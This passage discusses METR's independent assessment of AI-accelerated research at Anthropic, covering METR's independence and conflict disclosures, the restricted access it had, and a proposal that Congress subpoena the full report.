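That makes METR's independence matter more than it would if the data were public. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, apart from free use of the company's models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

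Anthropic could also decline requests. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the restricted access among the study's important limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

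Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some evidence against the idea that METR found what it expected to find. An evaluator that changes its mind after seeing private data is more credible than one whose views the data confirm, though the public still has to rely on the evaluator's account of the data.

METR's assessment drew on far more evidence than the February survey, and people outside Anthropic did the judging. But it was less open than a public index, because nobody else can recalculate its main conclusion. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full report without Anthropic having to publish it where competitors would see it.
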